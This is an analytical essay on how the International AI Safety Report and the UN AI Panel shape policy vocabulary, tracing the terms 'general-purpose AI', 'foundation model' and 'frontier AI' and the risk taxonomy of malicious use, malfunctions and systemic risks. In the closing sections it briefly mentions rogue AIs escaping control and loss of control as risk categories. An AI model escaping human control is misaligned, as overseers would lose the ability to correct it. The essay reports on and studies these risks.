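# How international AI assessments shape the vocabulary of AI policy

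## The assessments, and what it means to influence concepts

An international scientific assessment is a report by experts from many countries that summarises the published research on a subject for governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published such assessments since 1990, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) produces them for biodiversity. Artificial intelligence now has two. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) came out of a summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

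Both bodies may summarise evidence but may not recommend policy. Even a summary, though, needs terms, definitions and an order in which to present the risks. Officials who read it can use these in speeches, strategies and laws, whether or not they act on any particular finding.

### The Safety Report

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the summit's chair issued a statement, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). In it, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support an independent report on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the time. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the report, which was to summarise existing research without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. Three months later, the UK government set out procedures in *International Scientific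 Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). These included guiding principles that a UK government press release described as inspired by the practice of bodies like the IPCC.

An interim report followed in May 2024, for the next summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was published on 29 January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, with contributions from 96 experts, up from 75 for the interim report. A yearly report dates quickly in this field, so the team published two shorter "Key Updates" that autumn. The Office of the Chair's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced one on capabilities and risks in October, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management in November. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in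 time for a summit in India (International AI Safety Report, 2026, press release).

More than 30 people write the text, under Bengio and two lead writers. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers have full discretion over the content and use the comments they think appropriate.

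That last point separates the Safety Report from the IPCC, its model in climate policy. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, so they have accepted the wording before a summary comes out. No government has accepted the Safety Report's wording in that way, so a ministry that later uses it has chosen to do so. Members of the advisory panel may have encouraged that choice, since they are to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal. Britain will keep that role until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page.

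The scope of the assessments has changed since Bletchley. By the interim report of May 2024, "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, had replaced "frontier AI" as the name of the subject. The 2025 edition kept the term and concentrated on the most advanced systems. The 2026 edition also kept it, but narrowed the risks covered to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had discussed. In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the cut: careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is highest, and a narrower report would complement the new UN Panel. The cut was an editorial decision about what belongs under AI safety, and readers who rely on the 2026 edition will come away with a narrower view of the field.

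### The UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its records. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The Panel must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which it presents at a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It may also produce thematic briefs.

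The resolution is deliberately short on procedure. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* in June 2026. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose administrative link to the Panel and more say over nominations. Northern governments opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text that does not specify how the Panel should get its rules of procedure. Almost everyone wanted to keep the technology companies at a distance, but four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones.

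The Assembly voted the members in during February 2026 over strong objections from the United States, The Pioneer reported in *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. American support for the Safety Report seems to have weakened as well. A US Commerce Department official sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries does not include the United States. Two Americans sit on the UN Panel. But according to the Panel's own figures, three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, so a vocabulary that doesn't reach Washington will miss the government with the most direct hold on the industry.

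The Panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, first met in March 2026 and wrote its report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July and offers a "broad consensus" that binds no member to every point. It covers a much wider range of topics than the Safety Report, and the seven domains listed on its page include education, agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

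Resolution 79/325 confines the Panel to the non-military domain. The members apply this strictly, leaving out autonomous weapons altogether, as well as malicious use of chemical and biological technologies insofar as it concerns the military. Governments will therefore have to find their vocabulary for AI in war elsewhere.

The Panel's report does not fully keep to the ban on recommendations. It calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General has proposed, may help poorer countries. These remarks are mild, but a reader in a finance ministry would recognise them as advice. Still, both bodies mostly follow the rule, so they contribute findings and the language used to express them. Since neither body does original research, most of the findings come from other studies,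 but a definition or a way of grouping risks can be the assessment's own.

### Three ways of using research

Social scientists have argued since the 1970s over what it means for a government to "use" research. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of public policy, distinguished seven meanings in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later studies mostly work with three, and all but a couple of Weiss's categories fit into them fairly well.

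*Instrumental* use is use in the everyday sense, where someone with a decision to make reads a finding and acts on it. A strict definition adds that the person would have decided differently without the finding. Weiss thought this was rare because it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, a question that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive on time and offend no strong political interest. Single studies sometimes change decisions, she wrote, but "usually on relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions".

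AI offers one fairly clear case of evidence changing a decision. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. But these were company decisions, based on tests of the companies' own products. To show instrumental use of the Safety Report itself by a government, someone would have to show that the Report changed the government's decision and that the studies behind it would not have done so alone.

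Weiss's conditions also look hard to meet for much of AI policy at present. The United Nations report lists questions on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether productivity gains on single tasks add up across an economy, how far AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic, and whether existing governance instruments work. An official who wants a clear-cut finding on any of these will not get one, but reading the report can still change their idea of what the problem is.

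This is *conceptual* use, in which research changes how people understand a problem without settling what they do about it. Weiss called it the enlightenment model and thought it was the most common way for social research to reach policy. Carrie Conaway, whose career has spanned research and education policy, quotes Weiss's earlier observation that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Davies and Nutley (2015) complain that work on research use still concentrates on a lone decision-maker who starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it. Weiss also pointed out that wrong generalisations spread through conceptual use as easily as right ones.

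The UN Panel, for example, told policymakers in its July report that they face an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late, and it cited the 2026 Safety Report for the idea. The phrase would be stronger evidence of influence if it came from people with no connection to either group, because people who move between committees take their phrases with them. Bengio leads both. At least four other members of the UN Panel (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) had already worked on the Safety Report as writers, senior advisers or national nominees, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition.

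*Symbolic* use means using research to support a position held on other grounds. It also has a tactical form, in which a study's existence becomes a reason to delay a decision. At the launch of the UN Panel's report, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced that "the science is here", and UN News (2026) quotes his message to governments, "do not wait". The report, however, sets out the drawbacks of acting early and of acting late and leaves the choice to governments, as its mandate requires. Guterres was using the authority of the science to support a choice the scientists had not made. A defender could answer that he had read about the dangers and drawn the obvious conclusion, which would make the use conceptual. To tell which it was, we would need to know what he would have said if the report had come out differently, and we can rarely learn that from a speech alone.

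### Words, definitions, categories and frames

"Conceptual influence" is still too vague to trace through documents, because several different things can pass from an assessment to a policy text. The frame is the hardest of these to define. Definitions usually start from a 1993 article by Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication. For Entman, framing a subject means selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent, in a way that favours a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and how to address it. A frame need not include all four, and its effect depends partly on what it leaves in the background.

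Entman's last item matters for bodies that are not allowed to recommend policy, because a frame can make one remedy look natural even when the text recommends nothing. The UN Panel frames the "AI divide" between countries in this way, and its treatment also shows how a frame differs from the plainer things that can spread with it.

| What can spread | In the UN Panel's report | What taking it up would look like |
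|---|---|---|
| A word | "AI divide" | A ministry uses the phrase, in whatever sense |
| A definition | A gap in the capacity to shape AI as well as in access to it | The ministry counts a country with plenty of users and no say over the systems as being on the wrong side |
| A set of categories | Infrastructure, talent, and governance and public services | The ministry organises its strategy or its budget under these headings |
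| A frame | Dependence on foreign models costs a country control over standards and safeguards | The ministry treats reliance on foreign suppliers as the harm and looks for ways to reduce it |

The Panel can lead readers towards particular policies by how it describes the divide, without recommending any. If the divide is about access, the obvious remedy is cheaper connections and subscriptions. If it is about dependence, those subscriptions may make matters worse, and shared computing centres, local training programmes and national testing institutes start to look sensible.

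The four can spread separately. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) explains general-purpose AI as systems that "can do many different tasks", such as writing, coding and translating. This keeps the Safety Report's definition but puts it in simpler words. Other documents use the same term as the report without its definition, or have always defined the term differently. For example, "systemic risk" means harm from wide deployment across society in the Safety Report, but in the EU's AI Act it is a legal category for the most capable models. A search for matching phrases would miss the Australian page and wrongly count the AI Act.

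Three concepts from the Safety Report cover most of this range: a defined word ("general-purpose AI"), a set of categories (the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks), and a frame (the evidence dilemma). It is an open question whether such concepts last longer than the decisions governments make on the same evidence. There is a decent argument that they should. A decision has a date and someone responsible for it, and the next government can reverse it, but there is no procedure for repealing a category that officials are used to thinking with. But a word can stay in use after losing its meaning, and a frame can disappear unannounced, so concepts may look more durable than decisions only because their failures are harder to see. The AI assessments go back only to May 2024, so their record alone is too short to settle the question. The climate and biodiversity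 assessments have been running long enough for their influence on both concepts and decisions to fade.

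## General-purpose AI: the origin and spread of the term

The Safety Report did less to create the term "general-purpose AI" than either of its other two concepts. The term was in a draft of European law two and a half years before the interim report of May 2024. For most of that time it competed with "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford promoted, and "frontier AI", which the British government and several AI companies preferred. The three terms overlap a good deal, but "foundation model" describes how developers build and adapt a model, "frontier AI" describes how a model ranks against others, and "general-purpose AI" describes how many different things a model can do.

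### Before the AI Act

"General-purpose AI" resembles an older term from economics. Since the 1990s, economists have used "general-purpose technology" for inventions such as steam power and electricity, which spread through many industries, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. The usual reference is a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The UN Panel uses the phrase in this sense when it compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the Internet.

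The economists' term "general-purpose technology" describes a technology's role across a whole economy, whereas "general-purpose AI" describes what a single model or system can do. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, although the electric motor in a sewing machine does only one job. A chatbot that can do a hundred jobs is general-purpose AI even if nobody uses it. The United Nations report uses both phrases on the same page, so a hurried reader could easily confuse them.

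Some AI researchers had used "general-purpose AI" in another sense. For Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, it was the field's long-term goal, as he described it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His usage has stayed much the same. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, describes a recent talk at Cambridge in which Russell defined it as a model that could quickly learn high-quality behaviour in any task environment. Most people would call that artificial general intelligence. Russell is also a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, which uses the same term for products already on sale. The 2025 edition had anticipated this confusion and explained that several existing models already met its definition, while artificial general intelligence remained hypothetical.

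### An exemption in the Council's drafts

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and built it around the "intended purpose" of each AI system. A system meant for use in education or immigration control could count as high-risk, and its provider would then have to meet safety requirements. This approach suits products with a specific purpose, but *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives GPT-3 as an example that fits it poorly. OpenAI had already released this language model in June 2020, without any particular use in mind.

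Slovenia, which held the presidency of the Council (the body representing the member states' governments) in the second half of 2021, responded by proposing an exemption. Under a new Article 52a in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), a general purpose AI system had no intended purpose, so putting one on the market would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble, which describes such systems by listing "generally applicable functions", including speech recognition, video generation, question answering and translation. Anyone who built one of these systems into a high-risk product would take on the provider's duties. The term "general purpose AI" therefore entered European law-making as the name of a category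 to exclude, as Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* pointed out early on.

After France took over the presidency, it reversed the policy in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) deleted Article 52a and put obligations on providers whose general-purpose systems others might use for high-risk purposes. It exempted small and medium-sized companies, as well as providers who in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. It also formally defined the term, based on whether the provider intended the system to perform generally applicable functions, although the policy six months earlier had rested on the idea that these systems had no intended purpose. The French text applied to them "irrespective of the modality" in which they reached the market, including open-source release, and a version of that clause is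 still in the Act.

The Council kept provisions on general purpose AI in the position it adopted in December 2022, which SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises. Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers noticed the gap and decided to add provisions on general-purpose systems only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their account fits the Parliament better than the Council, which had been arguing about such provisions for a year by then.

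### "Foundation model" and the Parliament

A Stanford group of more than a hundred authors, led by Rishi Bommasani, introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, three months before the Slovenian text. They used it for a model that is trained on broad data, generally "using self-supervision at scale", and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text.

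*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) highlights two ideas from the Stanford paper, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a model gains abilities from its training data that nobody designed. Homogenisation means that one model serves many applications that would once have each needed their own. Homogenisation is harder for regulators to deal with, because a flaw in the shared model can appear in every product built on it.

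The Stanford researchers had considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because they thought it failed to convey that these models are unfinished and need adapting. Their choice, "foundation model", also drew criticism. At Stanford's workshop on the subject, the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the models castles in the air, with no foundation at all.

The European Parliament used the term "foundation model" in its version of the AI Act, which it adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). It defined a foundation model as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". It defined a general purpose AI system separately.

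The institutions entered negotiations with two terms for overlapping things. Researchers at the Commission, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024), compared the drafts and concluded that the best way to define a foundation model was through its general-purpose capabilities, measured with standardised evaluations. Under that definition, the word "foundation" adds little.

### "Frontier AI" at Bletchley

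"Frontier AI" was narrower, and quickly became prominent in policy debate. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They applied the term to highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. In the same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In November the British government held a summit focused on frontier AI.

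The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley contains all three terms in a single sentence. It defines the frontier of AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models", that could perform "a wide variety of tasks" and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes narrow AI whose capabilities could cause harm. The summit's posters used the word "frontier", but the declaration defined it mainly in terms of "general-purpose" AI. When the Safety Report stopped using "frontier AI" as the name of its subject six months later, it could use "general-purpose AI" instead, a phrase the participating governments had already accepted.

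### How the final Act got its term

The law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reports that negotiators seemed close in October to agreeing on graded rules for foundation models, but the larger member states then pulled back. Talks broke down on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of untested rules, and argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

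The new name took "general-purpose" from the Council and "model" from the Parliament. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note for ambassadors dated 28 November, the Spanish presidency explained that the proposal merged elements of both positions. The Council had wanted to regulate general purpose systems, while the Parliament wanted to regulate models before anyone built them into a system. The presidency added that a rule about general-purpose models would be technology-neutral. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, the Commission gave journalists much the same reason, saying that technical approaches might change, "so we were looking for a more general term".

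This is a sensible reason for a law that takes years to amend. "Foundation model" implies a particular method, in which developers train on broad data first and adapt the model afterwards, and a company using a different method could argue that the law did not apply to it. The spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools as well as answering questions, has been a mild test. The European Commission thinks agents need no definition of their own because the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. But the Commission is judging its own rules, and agents mostly run on the same kind of model as before, so a capable system built quite differently would be a harder test.

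The new term's definition drew heavily on that of the term it replaced. The Commission's compromise referred to training "using self-supervision at scale", which is Stanford's wording, and to "a wide range of distinctive tasks", which is the Parliament's. In a draft of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), negotiators changed "distinctive" to "distinct" and added that a model must display "significant generality". A recital on copyright in that draft still used the words "foundation models", which the drafters later replaced. In the final Act, as printed by the Council of the EU (2024), Recital 97 refers to "distinct tasks" and the next two recitals to "distinctive" ones.

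The Act also includes the concept of frontier AI, though it doesn't use the term. It places models in a stricter tier if their capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Governments had agreed on a very similar phrase at Bletchley a few weeks before this one appeared in the drafts.

### Is it a legal invention?

Khutsishvili, who works on AI ethics at Cambridge, argues that general-purpose AI "did not emerge from within the AI research community". She says the Act created the category to describe systems that already existed. According to her, scholars had rarely, if ever, used the term before then, and researchers already called such systems "foundation models". She worries that a legal label makes the field look more settled than it is.

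Lawmakers gave the term its current standing, as she says, but scholars had defined it before 2023. In autumn 2022, Carlos Gutierrez and four co-authors, including Boine, published *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Several of them were at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. The paper found that earlier writers had used the term in varying and ambiguous ways. It suggested defining a general-purpose AI system as one that can accomplish, or be adapted to accomplish, a range of distinct tasks, including some for which nobody "intentionally and specifically trained" it.

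Their paper was a response to the Council's drafts, and the Parliament later drew on it. In June 2023 the Parliament defined a general purpose AI system by its use in applications for which it was not "intentionally and specifically designed", which is the paper's phrase with one word changed.

The words are older than the drafts, but they had no agreed meaning. Russell was using them in 2019, and the Stanford group considered "general-purpose model" before the Slovenian text existed. Khutsishvili's claim is therefore roughly fair if it concerns a settled technical term before November 2021, and wrong if it concerns the years before the Act became law. Many definitions existed by 2023. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas, who collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including general-purpose AI.

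The term still appeared in the law before it appeared in the assessments. The Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024, and the interim Safety Report came out in May. The report's phrasing seems to come from the Bletchley Declaration, since it uses "a wide variety of tasks" where the Act has "a wide range of distinct tasks". But the declaration came two years after the Council's first draft, and the EU was among its signatories.

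The assessments then spread the term to places where the AI Act does not apply, such as the Australian government's page on the 2025 edition. The UN Panel's use of the term in July 2026 spread it most widely, because the Panel reports to the whole General Assembly, most of whose members have no comparable law. The Panel's definition, the ability "to perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks", is almost word for word the Safety Report's 2025 definition. Bommasani, who led the group that coined "foundation model", now helps write the Safety Report, which is about general-purpose AI.

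### What the definitions cover

The AI Act, the Safety Report and the UN Panel all describe general-purpose AI as able to perform many tasks rather than one, but they differ on almost all the details that would matter legally.

| | AI Act, Article 3(63) | Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | UN Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system | A model; Article 3(66) separately defines a system based on one | Both | "Systems", a word the Panel also uses for foundation models |
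| Generality | "Significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks | A wide variety of tasks, as opposed to one function or domain | A wide variety of tasks, as opposed to specific tasks in particular domains |
| Capability | Must perform the tasks "competently" | 2025: can perform the tasks or be adapted to; 2026: can perform them, with adaptable models included among the examples | Can perform the tasks or adapt to perform them |
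| Means of distribution | Makes no difference; pre-market research, development and prototyping are outside the definition | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

The row on models and systems has the largest practical consequences. Under the Act, a model is a component, and becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further parts such as a user interface. In this sense, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The Act sets different duties for models and systems, and these often fall on different companies. The assessments impose no duties, so they can treat the two together without harm, but a ministry that copied their definition into a statute would have to distinguish between them.

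Even specialists find it hard to distinguish an AI model from an AI system. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, screened 896 papers, and found that the boundary was often unclear. They found 83 definitions of a system but only 43 of a model. Lawmakers have defined general-purpose AI models without first defining an AI model. Sun and colleagues propose counting the trained parameters and the architecture as the model, and everything around them, including the interface, as the system.

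One of their cases is a Chinese companion app called AlienChat, whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the makers of the underlying model, because components of the app had drawn out the offending behaviour. If the same word had covered both the app and the model, the court would have had trouble even asking which developers were at fault.

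The clause on distribution is meant to stop companies from escaping the rules by changing how they deliver a model. The recitals list software libraries, online interfaces, downloads and physical copies as delivery methods. Developers who publish a model openly, with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), have lighter documentation duties unless the model falls into the stricter tier. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

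### A protein model and a small chatbot

AlphaFold 3, made by Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists it as general-purpose AI alongside language models and video generators, although most people would call it specialised. The report's reason is that users can adapt such models to various other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding the sites where small molecules bind, or designing cyclic peptides.

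AlphaFold 3 could count as either general-purpose or task-specific AI under the UN Panel's definition. It can adapt to new tasks, which would qualify it as general-purpose, but all of those tasks lie in one domain, which the Panel considers characteristic of task-specific AI.

AlphaFold 3 probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. AlphaFold 3 generates molecular structures. The rule has exceptions in both directions, so one could still argue that the model is general enough. But the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the subject of DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general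 purpose AI models* (2025), give weather modelling as an example of what is likely to be out of scope, even though a weather model also produces many kinds of forecast.

The disagreement is about how to count tasks. A biologist would count designing a peptide and finding a binding site as different tasks, while a Commission official would count both as biochemistry. None of the three definitions specifies how finely to divide the work, so "a wide variety" can mean nearly anything. Sun and colleagues cite a proposal by Burden and others to judge generality by underlying abilities instead, such as abstraction, quantitative reasoning and language comprehension. AlphaFold 3 would presumably do badly on that test, even if biologists find many uses for it.

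A simpler explanation for the Safety Report's generous reading may be that the report has to cover the risk of biological weapons, where protein models matter. At Bletchley, governments had mentioned dangerous narrow AI separately. The Safety Report's definition has no such clause, so protein models have to count as general-purpose to come within its scope. That is a reasonable choice for an assessment, but a company that used the report's list to work out its duties under the Act could get the wrong answer.

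A small open chatbot poses the opposite problem because it can fall below the Commission's compute threshold. Suppose a university publishes a language model with one billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^22 operations. This is about an eighth of the threshold. A model this size would need roughly 17 trillion tokens to reach it.

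Recital 98 of the Act, however, treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, as general enough. The university would then have to argue about whether its model performs tasks "competently", since a model this small may summarise and translate passably but fail at much else. The chatbot is plainly general-purpose AI as the assessments use the term, though its kind is not a main focus of the assessments. The Act's drafters chose a term that did not depend on technique, and officials have since had to reintroduce parameters, compute and types of output to decide whom it covers.

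### Where "frontier" has held on

American policymakers mostly used other terms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models", and California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates developers of "frontier models". SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is a thousand times the Commission's figure for general-purpose AI, and the university's chatbot would fall far below it.

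SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The European Parliament's June 2023 definition has the same three elements, in the same order and nearly the same words. Stanford's definition does not include the second element, so a common source there would not fully explain the resemblance. The EU dropped the term "foundation model", but two years later a nearly identical definition became law in California, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

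Critics object that "frontier" is a promotional word. Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued in 2024 that people should reject it. The word suggests pioneers and open land, which is flattering to companies that want to be seen as explorers. It also draws attention to the newest models and away from older systems that already cause harm. The term spread through an industry body and a paper with company co-authors, so the firms being discussed helped choose it.

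Defenders of "frontier" can reply that policy needs some word for the most capable models, and that "general-purpose" is too broad because it covers both a university's chatbot and the most powerful model in the world. A legislature can also make "frontier" less promotional by defining it with a number, as California did with its threshold of more than 10^26 training operations. Companies would probably not use that definition in their advertising.

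The reply works for SB 53 but less well for looser uses of the term. Without a numerical threshold, a frontier model is whatever matches the best current models, so the leading companies set the standard by releasing new products, and a model can drop out of the category without becoming any safer. With a fixed threshold, dangerous models may fall below it as developers get more out of each operation.

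The assessments have not avoided the word "frontier" either. The 2026 Safety Report relies on it to define "emerging risks". The UN Panel puts it in quotation marks in its executive summary, but uses it without them in a section heading a few pages later.

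## Sorting risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The interim report and both full editions of the Safety Report sort the risks of general-purpose AI into the same three categories. Malicious use covers harm that someone intentionally uses AI to cause. Malfunctions are harms from a system failing or acting in ways nobody intended, including loss of control. Systemic risks are harms from wide deployment across society, though the EU's AI Act uses the term differently. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), introduced the three together without citing a source for them at that point. The individual categories were older, but the combination is closer to being the Safety Report's own work than the term "general-purpose AI" is.

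### Where the headings came from

By early 2019, people who wrote about AI risk mostly divided it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. People thinking about misuse look for a malicious individual and try to change that person's motives or access, while people thinking about accidents look for an engineer and ask for more competence or caution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk.

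They proposed adding "structure", meaning the environment and incentives in which people build and use a technology. Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to start the war, even though the trains ran as planned. For AI, they mentioned monopolistic markets, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy, all of which the Safety Report later included among its systemic risks.

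But Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented structure as a perspective on every risk, including those that look like accidents. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The Safety Report turned this perspective into a third category of risk, alongside malicious use and malfunctions.

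*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted risks into four categories with different causes: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI). The Safety Report also uses the term "malicious use", and its malfunctions category would roughly cover both accidents inside organisations and AIs that escape control. Mazeika was in the writing group for the interim report and the 2025 edition, and the interim report thanks Hendrycks, so the earlier categories could easily have influenced the later ones. Without a citation, though, the only evidence that they did is the resemblance and the shared personnel.

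*Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the British government published in October 2023 for the Bletchley summit, may be a more direct source. It grouped the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and had a section on "cross-cutting risk factors", a label the interim report used seven months later. The interim report's main change was to widen loss of control into malfunctions, to include ordinary product failures and bias.

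The AI race, which Hendrycks and colleagues had treated as one of four kinds of risk, did not get its own heading. The interim report classes competitive pressure as a cross-cutting risk factor, which contributes to several risks at once. It distinguishes such factors from risks themselves, which combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The 2026 edition discusses competition in its chapter on risk management, as one of the market failures that make risks harder to manage.

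There is a good case for this, since a race between companies hurts nobody until a model fails or someone misuses it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, similarly sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks and discusses race dynamics separately. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked both how AI changes social structures and how those structures make AI more dangerous. The systemic heading covers only the first question, so anyone who takes only the three headings from the Safety Report will miss the second question and therefore the explanation of the Uber crash.

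### What each edition put under them

| Heading | Interim report, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
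| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

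The first two columns are nearly the same, apart from some renaming. The interim report used "product functionality issues" to include any gap between what a product can do and what people have been led to believe it can do, and it named misleading advertising as one cause. For example, some lawyers began using GPT-4 in their practice after hearing that it had scored around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and they faced severe professional consequences when it produced inaccurate citations. Later editions call the same topic "reliability", which emphasizes the model's output more and the seller's promises less.

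In 2024 and 2025, the systemic heading also covered risks that fitted nowhere else. Copyright disputes begin when a developer collects training data, before any system is deployed. Privacy could have gone under any of the three headings. In the 2025 edition, Bengio mentions systems that leak sensitive training data during use, which sounds like a malfunction, and malicious actors who use AI to infer private facts about people, which is malicious use.

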